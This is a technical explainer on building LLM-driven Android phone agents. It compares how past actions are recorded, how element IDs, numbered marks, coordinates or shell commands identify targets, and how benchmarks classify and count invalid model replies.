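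Separate messages probably help because the sample replies appear where the model's own reply will go, and because the message boundaries show where one screen ends and the next begins. A single message runs several screens together, each with its own element 2. The test used one model from early 2024, and the gap of 13 tasks isn't large, so the effect is worth checking on the model in question. This is easy to do because the words of the prompt stay the same.

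### What to record about past actions

Without the action history, the June 2023 agent completed 52 of its 70 tasks instead of 62. Mobile-Env also gives partial credit for progress within a task, and the average credit hardly changed, falling from 2.50 to 2.44. The average number of steps rose from 5.27 to 5.81. The agent evidently still made most of its progress without the history but failed to complete the last part of some tasks.

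Mobile-Env records the action strings themselves in the history, so an old element number may match a different element on the current screen. The history in the example prompt contains `INPUT(2, do ruby rose hair)`. Element 2 was the search button on the home screen, but on the results page it is the button that clears the query. A model that read the history literally would conclude that it had typed its search into the wrong place. The typed words make the meaning fairly clear in this case, but a model could tell almost nothing about where the agent had been from a history of `CLICK(3)`, `CLICK(7)` and `CLICK(3)`.

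Describing past actions in words avoids this. AutoDroid's prompt uses phrases such as "Start the File manager app". The harness can write such phrases without a language model by looking up the element's name before the screen changes. A language model can add details such as why it took the action and whether the action worked, but it must then generate extra text at every step.

### The same choices with newer models

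Im and colleagues compared several of these techniques on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, using 508 tasks from 66 apps. At each step, the agent sees a recorded screen and chooses an action, which counts as correct if human annotators accepted it as valid. The test then moves on to the next recorded screen. One wrong action fails the whole task, so these success rates can't be compared with Mobile-Env's.

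A simple agent was improved one part at a time, and the best version of each part was kept for the next comparison. In these comparisons, the two larger models received screenshots as well as text, while nano worked from HTML-like text.

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of raw replies, action only | 32.68% | 15.94% | 0.39% |
| Summary written before seeing the result, action only | 41.93% | 19.69% | 0.79% |
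| Summary written after seeing the result, action only | 42.72% | 24.61% | 1.38% |
| Summary after the result, thought and action | 40.94% | 32.68% | 3.74% |
| Summary after the result, action only, exemplars | 42.32% | 25.59% | 0.20% |

Replacing raw replies with summaries helped all three models. For GPT-4.1, summaries written before the model saw the result of its action worked nearly as well as those written afterwards. They also cost less, 12 cents per task instead of 16, and added no measurable delay because the model could write them while the harness carried out the action. Mini gained more from waiting for the result.

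The summaries seem to have helped these models mainly by making it easier to recognise that the task was finished. In Im and colleagues' supplementary results, the summaries written afterwards raise GPT-4.1's success rate by about four points instead of ten if the scoring leaves out the final step, where the agent has to declare the task finished. For mini, the gain disappears. The summaries can't have helped the agents escape cycles of wrong actions, as in the 2023 test, because a wrong action ends the task in MobiBench and the benchmark writes the history as if the agent had followed the recorded path.

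The thought line had a similar effect. It helped mini complete 41 more tasks, but only 15 more when the final step doesn't count. GPT-4.1 completed nine fewer with it, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-4.1 already had summaries of what had happened and what to do next, so another sentence of reasoning may have added little. Im and colleagues did not test the thought line with a raw record, where it might have mattered more.

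Exemplars barely helped GPT-4.1 or mini and raised the cost per task by around half. Nano completed one task out of 508 with them, compared with seven without. Yet Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that Im and colleagues tested separately, did best with exemplars, so model size alone is a poor guide to which prompt to use.

Many newer models reason before they reply, even if the output format has no thought line. The service can keep this reasoning separate from the reply, which makes the reply easier to parse. Im and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 at several levels of reasoning effort. It completed 40.55% of tasks with reasoning switched off and 44.29% at the highest level, while the time per task rose from 43 to 134 seconds. The modest gain suggests that choosing the next tap usually doesn't take much deliberation.

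Im and colleagues also added a prompt that asked the model to check each action before the harness carried it out. All three models did worse with the check, and GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 42.72% to 38.19%. The check corrected 80 errors but replaced 127 correct actions with wrong ones. The prompt's wording probably contributed to these false alarms, since it asked the model to be "extremely strict" and to reject an action that looked even slightly off. A milder prompt might do better, though it would also let more errors through.

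Small open models have even more trouble with finishing. Im and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 VL-7B and three models that other teams had trained to operate screens, all with about seven billion parameters. Qwen completed 3.35% of the tasks, and the best of the other three completed 7.68%. When Im and colleagues ignored two actions, opening the app and declaring the task finished, the rates rose to between 29% and 39%. They suspect that the training data is the cause, because each of these actions occurs only once per task in it, while clicks occur many times.

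A harness can open the app itself whenever the task names it. It can't as easily decide when to finish, because that depends on what the user asked for. AutoDroid's prompt requires the model to judge whether the earlier actions have already completed the task before it chooses an element. With this prompt and its hints about the app, GPT-4 judged completion correctly 93.7% of the time, GPT-3.5 41.8% and the trained Vicuna-7B 5.7%.

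## Turning a reply into a touch on the right element

The harness turns an action string into a touch using a table that it saves while making the markup. The table maps each element ID to its *bounding box*, the rectangle that the element fills on the screen. Android gives the box as the pixel coordinates of its top-left and bottom-right corners, measured from the top left of the screen.

### From CLICK(2) to a touch

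On WikiHow's home screen, the search button is element 2. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its box runs from (912, 72) to (1056, 216) on a screen 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high. When the model replies CLICK(2), the harness works through these stages:

```
Action string   CLICK(2)
Name            CLICK, which is on the list of actions
Argument        2, which is in the table
Bounding box    (912, 72) to (1056, 216)
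Center          ((912 + 1056) / 2, (72 + 216) / 2) = (984, 144)
Touch           finger down at (984, 144), then up
```

If the reply includes a thought, the harness first has to extract the action string. If the action name isn't on the list or the element ID isn't in the table, the harness stops because it has nothing to perform. In INPUT(1, salt, pepper and oil), only the first comma separates two arguments, so a harness that splits at every comma may search for "salt" alone.

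Mobile-Env has three basic actions. TOUCH puts a finger down at a point, LIFT raises it, and TEXT enters one token. The platform takes the point as fractions of the screen's width and height, so pixel (984, 144) becomes (0.911, 0.075). In June 2023, Zhang and colleagues translated the model's three actions into these as follows.

| Action string | What the harness performs |
|---|---|
| CLICK(id) | Three TOUCHes at the center of the box, then a LIFT |
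| INPUT(id, text) | The same click, then the text token by token, then Enter |
| SCROLL(direction) | Ten TOUCHes along a line between 20% and 80% of the screen's height or width, then a LIFT |

The three TOUCHes in a click amount to one finger resting briefly on the spot, since only the LIFT ends the contact.

INPUT combines several operations, which saves model calls but can cause side effects. Pressing Enter suits a search field, but in a form it may submit the form while other fields are still empty. The sequence also has no step that clears the field. On the results page, the search field already contains "do ruby rose hair", so INPUT(1, pixie cut) could search for both phrases together unless tapping the field clears the old text.

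Touching the center of an element's box is a sensible default, but it can have the wrong effect even when the element is correct. In many settings menus, a row has a name on the left and a switch on the right. Tapping the name opens another page, and only the switch changes the setting. If the harness has merged the row into one element, a touch at its center will always open the page. If a pop-up covers the center, the touch will land on the pop-up instead of the element.

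A harness with accessibility access can avoid these coordinates by having Android activate the element directly. This fails when only a container around the element accepts clicks, which is common. An ordinary touch still works then, because Android also passes it to the containers.

After the touch, the harness has to wait for the app to react. If it reads the screen too early, it gets the old screen, and the model may treat the tap as failed and repeat it. Repeating a tap on a button that adds an item to a shopping cart would add a second one. A fixed pause is simple but wastes time on fast screens. The harness can also read the screen repeatedly until two readings match, though they may never match on a page with a playing video or a countdown.

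*Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* introduced DailyDroid, a benchmark of everyday phone tasks, in April 2026. In the fastest set-up tested, successful runs averaged 22.5 seconds per step. Only about half of that was spent waiting for the model, and part of the rest went to pauses that let the emulator load the next page.

### A valid ID for the wrong element

A reply can pass all of the harness's checks and still name the wrong element, as one of ChatGPT's did on WikiHow in June 2023. The first exemplar in its prompt showed a home screen whose search button was element 2, followed by the reply INPUT(2, hide gauges). On the screen ChatGPT had to act on, the search button was element 1. ChatGPT chose element 2, while GPT-3.5 chose the right element. Zhang and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's mistake to the exemplar.

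We can't tell from a single case how often such copying happens. The consequences depend on what the copied number refers to. On the results page in the second exemplar, element 2 clears the search query, so INPUT(2, pixie cut) would empty the search field and then type the words. The search would succeed if the cursor were in the field. On another screen, element 2 could be a button that deletes something.

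Small numbers make copying hard to detect because nearly every screen has an element 2. If the harness drew its IDs at random from a large range, a copied ID would usually not exist on the current screen, and the harness could reject it. The prompt could also require the element's label next to its number, as in CLICK(2, Search), so that the harness could compare the label with its table and catch a mismatch. The label check wouldn't help when the model chooses the wrong article and gives that article's title correctly.

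Labels can't replace IDs altogether, because many screens use the same label more than once. A shop's app may show an "Add" button next to every product, and CLICK(Add) wouldn't specify which one to press. An ID would, but the model still has to work out which button belongs to which product. Models can also confuse elements with different labels. In the DailyDroid tests, they sometimes confused the fields for a last name and a phone number when creating a contact.

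An ID can also go stale between the model's choice and the touch. Suppose a mail app shows messages in rows 160 pixels high, and the model chooses the second message, whose center is 480 pixels from the top. While the model is generating its reply, a new message arrives and pushes every row down by 160 pixels. The harness touches the screen at 480 pixels and hits the message that used to be first. If the action was to delete, the agent deletes the wrong message even though the reply was valid.

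Reading the screen again just before the touch isn't enough. If the harness rebuilds its table, the new numbering assigns the model's chosen ID to a different message. The harness has to compare the element's text and resource name with those given to the model, and query the model again if they don't match. The screen can still change in the short gap between this reading and the touch.

App developers could make such comparisons easier by following the recommendation in *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* to give every interactive element a unique and descriptive identifier in the code. That would work well for fixed controls such as a search button. But rows in a list usually come from a single template and share its identifiers, so the harness would still need their text to tell them apart.

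### Element IDs, set-of-mark numbers and coordinates

A model that accepts images can identify its target without markup. In *set-of-mark*, the harness draws a numbered label on each element in the screenshot, and the model replies with the number of its target. Alternatively, the model receives an ordinary screenshot and replies with the coordinates of the point to touch.

| | Element ID | Set-of-mark number | Coordinates |
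|---|---|---|---|
| Example reply | `CLICK(2)` | `TAP(13)` | `TAP(984, 144)` |
| Screen information for the model | Markup | Screenshot with numbered labels | Plain screenshot |
| What the harness needs for the touch | The element's box | The labelled element's box | The size of the screenshot and the screen |
| Error that the harness can't detect | Another element's ID | Another element's number | A point outside the intended element |

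Set-of-mark still needs a source for the boxes. If the harness takes them from the view hierarchy, an element missing from the hierarchy gets no label, so the model can't select it even though it appears in the screenshot. The labels can also cover small icons or crowd a busy screen.

Coordinates avoid both problems but require the model to locate the target precisely. The search button in the example is 144 pixels wide and high, so a touch can miss its center by up to 72 pixels in each direction, which is less than 7% of the screen's width and less than 4% of its height. The harness also has to account for any resizing. If it halves the screenshot to save tokens, the button will be at (492, 72) in the resized image. The harness must then double the model's coordinates, or it will touch a point near the middle of the toolbar.

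A phone can execute a touch at almost any coordinates within the screen's limits. An agent that uses coordinates may therefore produce fewer invalid responses than one that uses element IDs, even if it chooses the wrong target more often.

### The 2024 tests with GPT-4V

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested both image methods on 40 of their WikiHow tasks, mainly with GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time. The average reward in the table is based on the partial credit Mobile-Env gives.

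| Model | Numbered marks | Exemplars | Success rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | Yes | 2 | 10% | 0.90 |
| GPT-4V | Yes | None | 5% | 0.70 |
| GPT-4V | No | 2 | 3% | 0.33 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Yes | 2 | 0% | 0.28 |

The first and third rows compare marks with coordinates. With only 40 tasks, 10% is four successes and 3% is about one, so the success rates are weak evidence on their own. The rewards are more convincing, because GPT-4V earned nearly three times as much with marks. Even without exemplars, it earned more with marks than with coordinates and two exemplars. In one run without marks, the model described the right plan but gave coordinates that missed the target.

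Marks made it easier for image agents to locate the target, but these agents were still far behind text agents. In June 2024, Zhang and colleagues also reported results on 74 tasks in ordinary internet-connected apps, including Android's settings, a food delivery service and film review apps. They gave the text agents markup and the image agents screenshots with marks.

| Model | Success rate from text | Success rate from screenshots |
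|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (GPT-4V for screenshots) | 43.24% | 3.04% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 32.43% | 2.70% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the markup, which gives the words on the screen and descriptions of the icons as text. A vision model has to read the words from pixels and infer what each icon does. But the gap also reflects missing actions. A sizeable share of the image agents' replies contained a thought but no action, and these would have failed however well the model understood the screenshot.

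For a general-purpose model in mid-2024, text was a better input than images on these tasks. LLaMA-3-70B, an open model that received only text, completed 40.54% of them, far more than either image agent.

### Adding screenshots to the text in 2026

DailyDroid has 75 tasks in 25 widely used apps, with an easy, a medium and a hard task for each app. *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* used these tasks to compare simplified HTML alone with the same HTML plus a screenshot. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini, attempted every task once with each type of input, with a limit of ten steps.

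| Model | Input | Tasks completed | Success rate | Steps per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Text | 20 | 26.7% | 6.30 |
| GPT-4o | Text and screenshot | 24 | 32.0% | 5.71 |
| o4-mini | Text | 22 | 29.3% | 7.36 |
| o4-mini | Text and screenshot | 25 | 33.3% | 7.00 |

With the screenshot, each model completed three or four more tasks out of 75. Each combination ran only once, so chance could explain either difference, though both models did better. The result doesn't reverse the 2024 finding, because these agents always had the text too. It also doesn't measure the best models of 2026, since both models were already old by then.

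The images helped in some individual runs. In one task, the agent had to call someone and hang up. It couldn't find the hang-up button from text alone, but recognised the red icon in the screenshot. In the same task, the text-only agent typed an emoji into a message but failed to press the send button. In Google Play Books, only the screenshot showed how far the user had read.

In other runs, the model could see the target in the screenshot and tell what to do next, but the target was missing from the text, so the model had no element to select. Agents in this position often kept exploring until they ran out of steps. To touch an element that the tree omits, an agent needs, as well as the screenshot, a way to give coordinates or a mark that comes from the image itself. The study did not test screenshots without text because its agent framework, AutoTask, did not support them.

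Screenshots made successful runs about 25 times as expensive. For GPT-4o, the average cost rose from about nine cents to $2.46. At the study's price of $2.50 per million input tokens, that pays for almost a million tokens, or more than 170,000 per step. A phone screenshot normally takes up a few thousand tokens at most in a vision model, so this set-up probably sent its images in an unusually wasteful form. The increase should be much smaller with other harnesses.

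### Models trained to find the point

Later vision models find targets much better, and many were trained to do so. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (June 2026), Gu and colleagues ran three screenshot agents on AndroidWorld and on MobileWorld, a harder benchmark with longer tasks that more often involve several apps.

| Model | Extra training on phone use | AndroidWorld | MobileWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
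| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | Yes | 69.3% | 43.2% |
| MAI-UI-8B | Yes | 68.1% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | No | 57.8% | 13.3% |

MAI-UI-8B, with about 8 billion parameters, outperformed Qwen3-VL-32B, with about 32 billion, on both benchmarks. Training on phone use is the obvious explanation, but it may not be the only one because the models come from different teams. Qwen3-VL-32B, the general-purpose model, also did far better than GPT-4V had in 2024. The benchmarks differ too much to measure the improvement exactly, but a success rate of 57.8% from screenshots would have been remarkable then.

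In *LLaDA-UI*, for example, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than six million samples of people's requests and the matching actions on phones, computers and websites. The phone recordings cover more than 170 apps in Chinese and English. In samples that teach only element grounding, the model receives an instruction and a screenshot and returns the target point directly. For whole tasks, it writes its reasoning and then an action, each between its own pair of tags. The 16.7-billion-parameter model beat the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B on four of six tests of grounding and navigation.

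A model like this doesn't need element IDs, but it isn't zero-shot, because it has practised on recorded phone use.

### Commands instead of touches

An agent can also work without using the screen. Android is based on Linux, and a computer connected through the Android Debug Bridge can send it commands to list files, query databases, open apps or change settings. The coding agents that outperformed the best screenshot agent on AndroidWorld used only such commands. At each step, the model receives the task and the last command's output and replies with the next command.

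Gu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a request to delete the video backup_funny_zebra.mp4 from the Movies folder. The screenshot agent took seven steps to open the Files app, find the folder and confirm the deletion. The command-line agent took three steps to list the folder, remove the file and list the folder again. It identified the file by name, which stays the same if a banner appears or a list moves. A wrong name is still dangerous if it matches another file, because the command will delete that file without an error.

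Claude Code with Opus 4.7 completed 51.9% of MobileWorld tasks by using commands, while the best screenshot agent in the same study completed 43.2%. Claude Code and the other coding agents had no special training for phones. Their prompt contained general advice about Android, such as checking the device's state before and after a change, but nothing about particular tasks or apps.

Gu and colleagues also wrote solutions by hand, with a language model's help, to find out how many tasks could be solved with commands. They solved 103 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks and 101 of the 117 MobileWorld tasks they used. Most of the unsolved tasks involved reading a photographed receipt, drawing freehand, taking a picture or recording sound. Some information, such as certain labels in Google Maps, was available only on an app's screens.

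A third test was designed to favour commands. Gu and colleagues created 45 tasks that are awkward on a touchscreen, such as deleting every installation file in a folder or finding the three largest categories of spending. The command-line agents completed between 60.7% and 68.9% of them, and the screenshot agents between 22.2% and 33.3%. The command-line agents took 10.7 steps on average, and the screenshot agents took 18.6.

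The relative gap was widest on tasks that combine several apps, such as checking whether anyone sent a text during yesterday's meetings. No screenshot agent completed more than about 11% of these, while the command-line agents completed 26% to 48%. A screenshot agent has to carry the meeting times from one app to another, but a command-line agent can print both sets of records and compare them. These scores are good evidence that commands suit such requests, though they don't measure how common the requests are in daily life.

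Syntax errors in commands greatly reduce some models' success rates. When a file name or message contains quotation marks or spaces, the command has to mark them correctly or Android will misread it. Gu and colleagues gave the agents four tools that handled this when reading, writing or searching for files and when querying databases. With GPT-5.3 Codex, the success rate on AndroidWorld rose by 11.8 points in one harness and 14.3 in another, but most other combinations of model and harness barely changed. Part of the apparent weakness in operating a phone was evidently trouble writing valid commands.

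Both kinds of agent failed most often by departing from what the task specified. Among their other failures, screenshot agents tended to repeat steps or stop too early, while command-line agents more often acted against their own reasoning or failed to check the result properly.

Android normally keeps each app's private database closed to other apps and to the command line, so some shortcuts that work on an emulator probably wouldn't work on a customer's phone. Cost is also an obstacle, since the experiments used about $8,000 of model calls in total and the strongest results came from large proprietary cloud models.

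### Choosing a way to name the target

Element IDs in markup are still the natural choice for a text-only model, especially a small one running on the phone. The harness can also check each reply against the list of IDs. For privacy, *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* recommends trying text alone before also requesting screenshots, because text needs only accessibility access, while screenshots also need permission to record the screen.

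The weak point is the dependence on Android's accessibility tree. The DailyDroid project first tried an emulator with a recent version of Android, but went back to Android 11 because the accessibility service couldn't retrieve detailed trees for most of the system's own apps. Before committing to markup, a builder should test whether the service returns detailed trees for the actual apps on the actual phone, because no prompt can make up for an empty tree.

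Set-of-mark makes most sense for a general vision model that reads screens well but places coordinates poorly. The evidence cited here for it dates from 2024, and a model trained on coordinates may not need the marks. Coordinates are the better choice for apps that draw their own screens and report few elements to Android, if the model has proved able to hit small targets. A harness can also combine methods, using an element ID when the tree contains the target and coordinates when it doesn't.

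For files, settings and large collections of records, a command is usually shorter and easier to check than a series of taps. Gu and colleagues propose agents that use commands for some steps and the screen for others. Such an agent could find the right photo with a command and then edit it on the screen.

App makers can restrict an agent whichever method it uses. ByteDance's Doubao phone assistant had special access to the screen on a prototype ZTE phone, which let it operate other companies' apps. Several widely used apps soon restricted it over security and privacy concerns, and ByteDance had to reduce what the assistant could do.

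## Recognising and counting invalid responses

The harness has to check each reply before carrying out an action on the screen. Counting the replies it can't execute shows how much of an agent's difficulty comes from the form of its replies. The count also depends on what the harness accepts, and researchers have classified and counted invalid responses in different ways.

### The check that fails

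The harness checks that a reply contains a well-formed action string, then that the action's name, the element ID and any other argument are allowed, in that order. The first check a reply fails determines its type of invalid response. The examples below assume Mobile-Env's five actions from early 2024 (CLICK, INPUT, SCROLL, GOBACK and ANSWER) and WikiHow's home screen, which has elements 0 to 4.

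| Type | Example | Origin of the example |
|---|---|---|
| No action | "I should search for the article first." | Invented |
| Broken syntax | `ANSWER: salt, pepper and oil` | Real form, invented text |
| Unknown action | `SHARE`, `READ(4)`, `SUMMARIZE(4)` | Real |
| Non-existent element | `CLICK(17)` | Invented |
| Wrong argument | `SCROLL(SIDEWAYS)` | Invented |

The real examples come from the tests Zhang and colleagues ran in early 2024. `ANSWER: ...` has the right action name and some text, but a colon instead of brackets. Mobile-Env's prompt labels the two lines of a reply "THINK:" and "ACTION:", so the model was probably extending that pattern.

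SHARE has the same form as GOBACK, which also takes no arguments, so it passes the syntax check but is invalid because no action has that name. Some WikiHow tasks require the agent to share an article. Sharing takes several taps on the phone, beginning with the "More options" menu, and the model output the goal instead of the next tap.

AgentLM-7B produced READ(4) and SUMMARIZE(4) when it had to answer a question about an article on testing remote controls. It wrote that it should read through the article to find the information. A person would do that, but the harness has nothing to perform, because the markup already gives the model the text on the screen.

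A reply can have more than one fault. READ(17) has an unknown action name and refers to a non-existent element, but the harness stops at the name and never looks up the ID. A low count of non-existent elements may therefore mean that a model picks real elements, or only that few of its replies reach that check.

Two other faults can look like invalid responses in a log. If the model service cuts a reply off at a length limit, the reply may contain a thought but no action. A reply may also use an element ID that was valid when the harness sent the markup but has since gone stale. Recording why each reply ended and which version of the screen it refers to helps distinguish these faults from invalid responses.

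### Prose from LLaMA-13B in June 2023

In the earliest Mobile-Env tests, LLaMA-13B stopped giving actions and began writing prose, despite two exemplars and a prompt adapted to it. Of the 70 WikiHow tasks in that version, ChatGLM-6B completed 29%, LLaMA-13B 51% and GPT-3.5 89%.

These three success rates combine format errors with every other kind of error, so they don't rank the models by how well they kept to the format. LLaMA-13B completed about 36 tasks and ChatGLM-6B about 20, even though ChatGLM-6B was built for conversation and should have been better at following instructions. Finding out how much of this gap came from the form of the replies required counting the invalid ones.

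### Rates for LLaMA-2 and AgentLM in early 2024

Zhang and colleagues counted invalid responses on the 150 WikiHow tasks from early 2024. They compared the chat versions of LLaMA-2, Meta's open model family from 2023, with AgentLM, a version of LLaMA-2 trained further on decision-making tasks. All six models ran at a low temperature of 0.1 and were given two exemplars, so the rates aren't strictly zero-shot. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the measured rates.

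| Model | Invalid actions | Valid actions in 15 steps | Chance of five valid replies in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 81.27% | 2.8 | 0.02% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 33.99% | 9.9 | 13% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 29.87% | 10.5 | 17% |
| AgentLM-7B | 15.44% | 12.7 | 43% |
| AgentLM-13B | 13.45% | 13.0 | 49% |
| AgentLM-70B | 3.12% | 14.5 | 85% |

Four out of five replies from LLaMA-2-7B, the smallest LLaMA-2 model, were invalid, meaning the harness could not use them. The 13-billion-parameter model gave less than half as many invalid replies, and the 70-billion-parameter model gave only slightly fewer than that. Beyond 13 billion parameters, training mattered more than size. AgentLM-7B had about half the invalid rate of LLaMA-2-70B with a tenth of its parameters.

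Each rate combines all types of invalid action, so a model that always wrote `ANSWER:` with a colon could have the same rate as one that always invented actions, although the colon error would be much easier to fix.

### What an invalid reply costs

Suppose that an invalid reply uses up a step and the harness then queries the model again. With a limit of 15 steps and an invalid rate *r*, the expected number of valid actions is 15 × (1 − *r*). This is 15 × 0.1873, or about 2.8, for LLaMA-2-7B and about 14.5 for AgentLM-70B. Most of the WikiHow tasks took people around five steps, so on average LLaMA-2-7B would have run out of steps before finishing such a task, even if every valid action had been correct.

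LLaMA-2-7B averaged 2.8 valid actions per full-length run, but some runs could contain more by chance. If every reply had the same independent chance of being valid, about 13% of these runs would contain at least five valid actions. The model completed 4% of the tasks, so wasted steps could account for most of its failures. They can't account for LLaMA-2-13B's failures, because by the same calculation more than 99% of its full-length runs would contain at least five valid actions, yet it completed only 11.33% of the tasks.

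Invalid replies probably aren't independent, because a model that sees the same screen again tends to repeat its mistake. The failures then cluster, so some runs lose nearly all their steps and others lose none.

Bunching also distorts the rate of invalid replies. Suppose nine out of ten runs finish in five steps without an error, while the tenth produces 15 invalid replies and times out. The log then contains 60 replies, 15 of them invalid, so the rate is 25%, even though only one run in ten had trouble with the format. Stuck runs are longer than successful ones, so they contribute more replies to the total. It helps to report the share of runs with at least one invalid reply alongside the share of invalid replies.

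Invalid replies do far more harm if the harness ends the run at the first one. A five-step task then needs five valid replies in a row, which has a probability of (1 − *r*)⁵. AgentLM-70B would manage this 85% of the time and LLaMA-2-70B only 17%. Even a 2% rate of invalid replies would end about a quarter of 15-step runs early, whereas if each error only used up a step, the same rate would lose about a third of a step per run on average.

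### Format and action counted separately

In AndroidArena's tests from February 2024, Xing and colleagues divide the failures into *invalid format*, a reply that departs from the format in the prompt, and *invalid action*, a reply whose action is outside the permitted set. The agent has to put its action between two # signs, as in `#click [nd725]#`, and can choose from eleven actions, more than twice as many as in Mobile-Env.

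The results appear only as bar charts, and the paper is inconsistent about which chart is which. One chart's scale runs to 70% and the other's to 2.5%. According to the captions, the larger values are for invalid actions and the smaller ones for invalid formats, but the running text reverses them. If the captions are right, the models nearly always wrote their replies in the required form but often chose actions that weren't allowed. If the text is right, they chose permitted actions but often failed to write them in the required form.

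The captions are more reliable than the text. An appendix repeats both charts for all 13 apps with the same captions, so all four captions would have to be wrong for the text to be right. The format also makes a low error rate plausible, because a harness can find the pair of # signs anywhere in the reply, even if extra prose comes before the action, and the prompt includes two examples.

On that reading, the ratio of invalid formats stayed within about 2.5% for every model and app, while invalid actions were a serious problem for some combinations of model and app. LLaMA-2 had notably higher ratios of both than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. LLaMA-2 13B completed 2.3% of the single-app tasks and LLaMA-2 70B completed 12.7%, compared with 44.9% for GPT-3.5 and 75.9% for GPT-4.

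AndroidArena's rate of format errors is lower than Mobile-Env's invalid-response rate of 30% or more for the same models, but the two results are compatible. Mobile-Env counted broken syntax and unknown actions together, and unknown actions may have made up most of the total. It also required the thought and the action on separate lines, which is easier to get wrong than AndroidArena's pair of # signs.

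### The categories of other benchmarks

AndroidArena's terms resemble those of Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentBench*, a set of eight environments that includes databases, web shopping and a Linux command line but no phones. They tested 27 models and sorted each run by the way it ended:

- the task ended normally;
- the record of the run became too long for the model, which happened only with two older OpenAI models;
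- the model broke the required format;
- the model kept to the format but chose an invalid action;
- the agent reached the turn limit or repeated itself for many turns.

AgentBench's categories describe runs, while Mobile-Env and AndroidArena count replies, so their percentages can't be compared directly. If an invalid reply ends a run after nine valid ones, AgentBench counts one invalid run out of one, while the other two count one invalid reply out of ten.

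Liu and colleagues say that invalid formats and actions mostly result from poor instruction following, and that exceeded turn limits often result from weak multi-turn ability. The second diagnosis doesn't hold for every harness. In a harness that counts each invalid reply as a step, most of LLaMA-2-7B's runs would end at the step limit. These runs would look like failures of long-term planning if they were classified by how they ended, even though the model had rarely given a usable action.

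Later benchmarks classify invalid responses differently. *LifelongAgentBench* (2025), which tests whether agents improve over a series of tasks, puts all format violations in one category, separate from wrong final answers in the correct format and failures to submit any answer. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for testing agents of many kinds, distinguishes parsing failures from tool-calling errors, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, misnaming a parameter or giving a value that breaks the tool's rules.

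Even *UniACE*'s finer scheme can put similar mistakes into different categories. It treats a missing field as a parsing failure, but a value that isn't allowed as an error in the tool call. By that rule, INPUT(pixie cut), which lacks an element ID, would be a parsing failure, while INPUT(17, pixie cut) on a screen with five elements would be an error in the call. A language model assigns the categories after the run and may choose several for the same failure. For most invalid responses, a program could assign the category exactly, because the harness already detects which check failed.

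### Fewer invalid actions, fewer completed tasks

A model that produces fewer invalid actions doesn't necessarily complete more tasks. AgentLM-13B's rate of invalid actions was less than half of LLaMA-2-70B's (13.45% against 29.87%), but it completed fewer of the WikiHow tasks (14.67% against 20%).

The difference in success is eight tasks out of 150, which could be chance, but if valid replies mattered most, AgentLM-13B should have been well ahead. The comparison with LLaMA-2-13B, which has the same size and architecture, also suggests that other factors mattered more. AgentLM-13B's extra training reduced invalid actions by about 20 percentage points but raised success by a little over three, from 17 tasks to 22.

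A valid reply guarantees only that an action will be carried out on the phone. AgentLM-13B produced about 13 usable actions in every 15 steps, more than enough for a typical task, but still failed six out of seven tasks. The model with five times as many parameters lost more steps to invalid replies but evidently chose better actions in the remaining steps.

AgentLM-70B, the largest AgentLM model, is an even clearer case of failures that invalid actions probably don't explain. In June 2024, Zhang and colleagues ran it on their 74 tasks in internet-connected apps, and it completed 13.51% of them. On WikiHow, only 3.12% of its actions had been invalid. Its invalid rate may well have been higher in the unfamiliar apps, but only an enormous rise would explain such a low score.

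More recent tests show the same gap between choosing a kind of action and choosing the right target. *AndroidLens* (2025), a benchmark of long phone tasks, compares each of an agent's actions with a reference action. When the reference was a click, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model trained to operate screens, chose the right type of action 94.45% of the time but clicked the right place only 62.34% of the time. About a third of its clicks were therefore well-formed but landed on the wrong spot.

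### GPT-4's extra line break

Strong models also made format errors. In the WikiHow tests, GPT-4 was the best of the models below at moving between pages but did worse than LLaMA-2-70B at answering questions.

| Model | Moving between pages | Acting within a page | Answering questions | All 150 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 10.17% | 0% | 0% | 4.00% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 27.12% | 0% | 2.50% | 11.33% |
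| LLaMA-2-70B | 30.51% | 7.84% | 20.00% | 20.00% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 35.59% | 23.53% | 32.50% | 30.67% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 49.15% | 54.90% | 35.00% | 47.33% |
| GPT-4 | 61.02% | 50.98% | 7.50% | 43.33% |

GPT-4 tended to insert an extra line break between its thought and an ANSWER action, which made the harness reject the reply. When it clicked, typed or scrolled, it put the thought and action on consecutive lines, as the prompt required. In one run, it found an article on cooking filet mignon and answered that the meat needs only salt, pepper and a bit of oil. The harness rejected this answer because of the extra line break, although the brackets, action name and text were correct.

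Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish why this happened almost only with ANSWER, but they suspect a pattern the model learned in training. One plausible source is ordinary chat, where models often leave a blank line between their reasoning and the final answer. A sentence about filet mignon looks more like a final answer than CLICK(3) does.

The blank line may have changed the ranking of the models. On the 110 tasks without a question, GPT-4 completed 62 and LLaMA-3-70B completed 57. On the 40 tasks with a question, GPT-4 completed three and LLaMA-3-70B completed 14, which put LLaMA-3-70B ahead overall, 71 to 65. If GPT-4 had answered 11 questions, as Claude 3 Opus did, it would have finished first with 73. LLaMA-3-70B's higher overall rate therefore mostly reflects that it was better at leaving out the blank line, not that it was the better phone agent.

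Superfluous line breaks were also common in the June 2024 tests with internet-connected apps, appearing in more than half of the replies from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Both models still did comparatively well in those tests when they worked from text, so many of these replies must have done no harm or left the model enough steps to finish the task.

### Thoughts without an action

When models from the same two companies worked from screenshots, they often failed more seriously, by replying with only a thought and no action. This happened in about 26.40% of GPT-4V's replies and 10.87% of Claude 3 Opus's.

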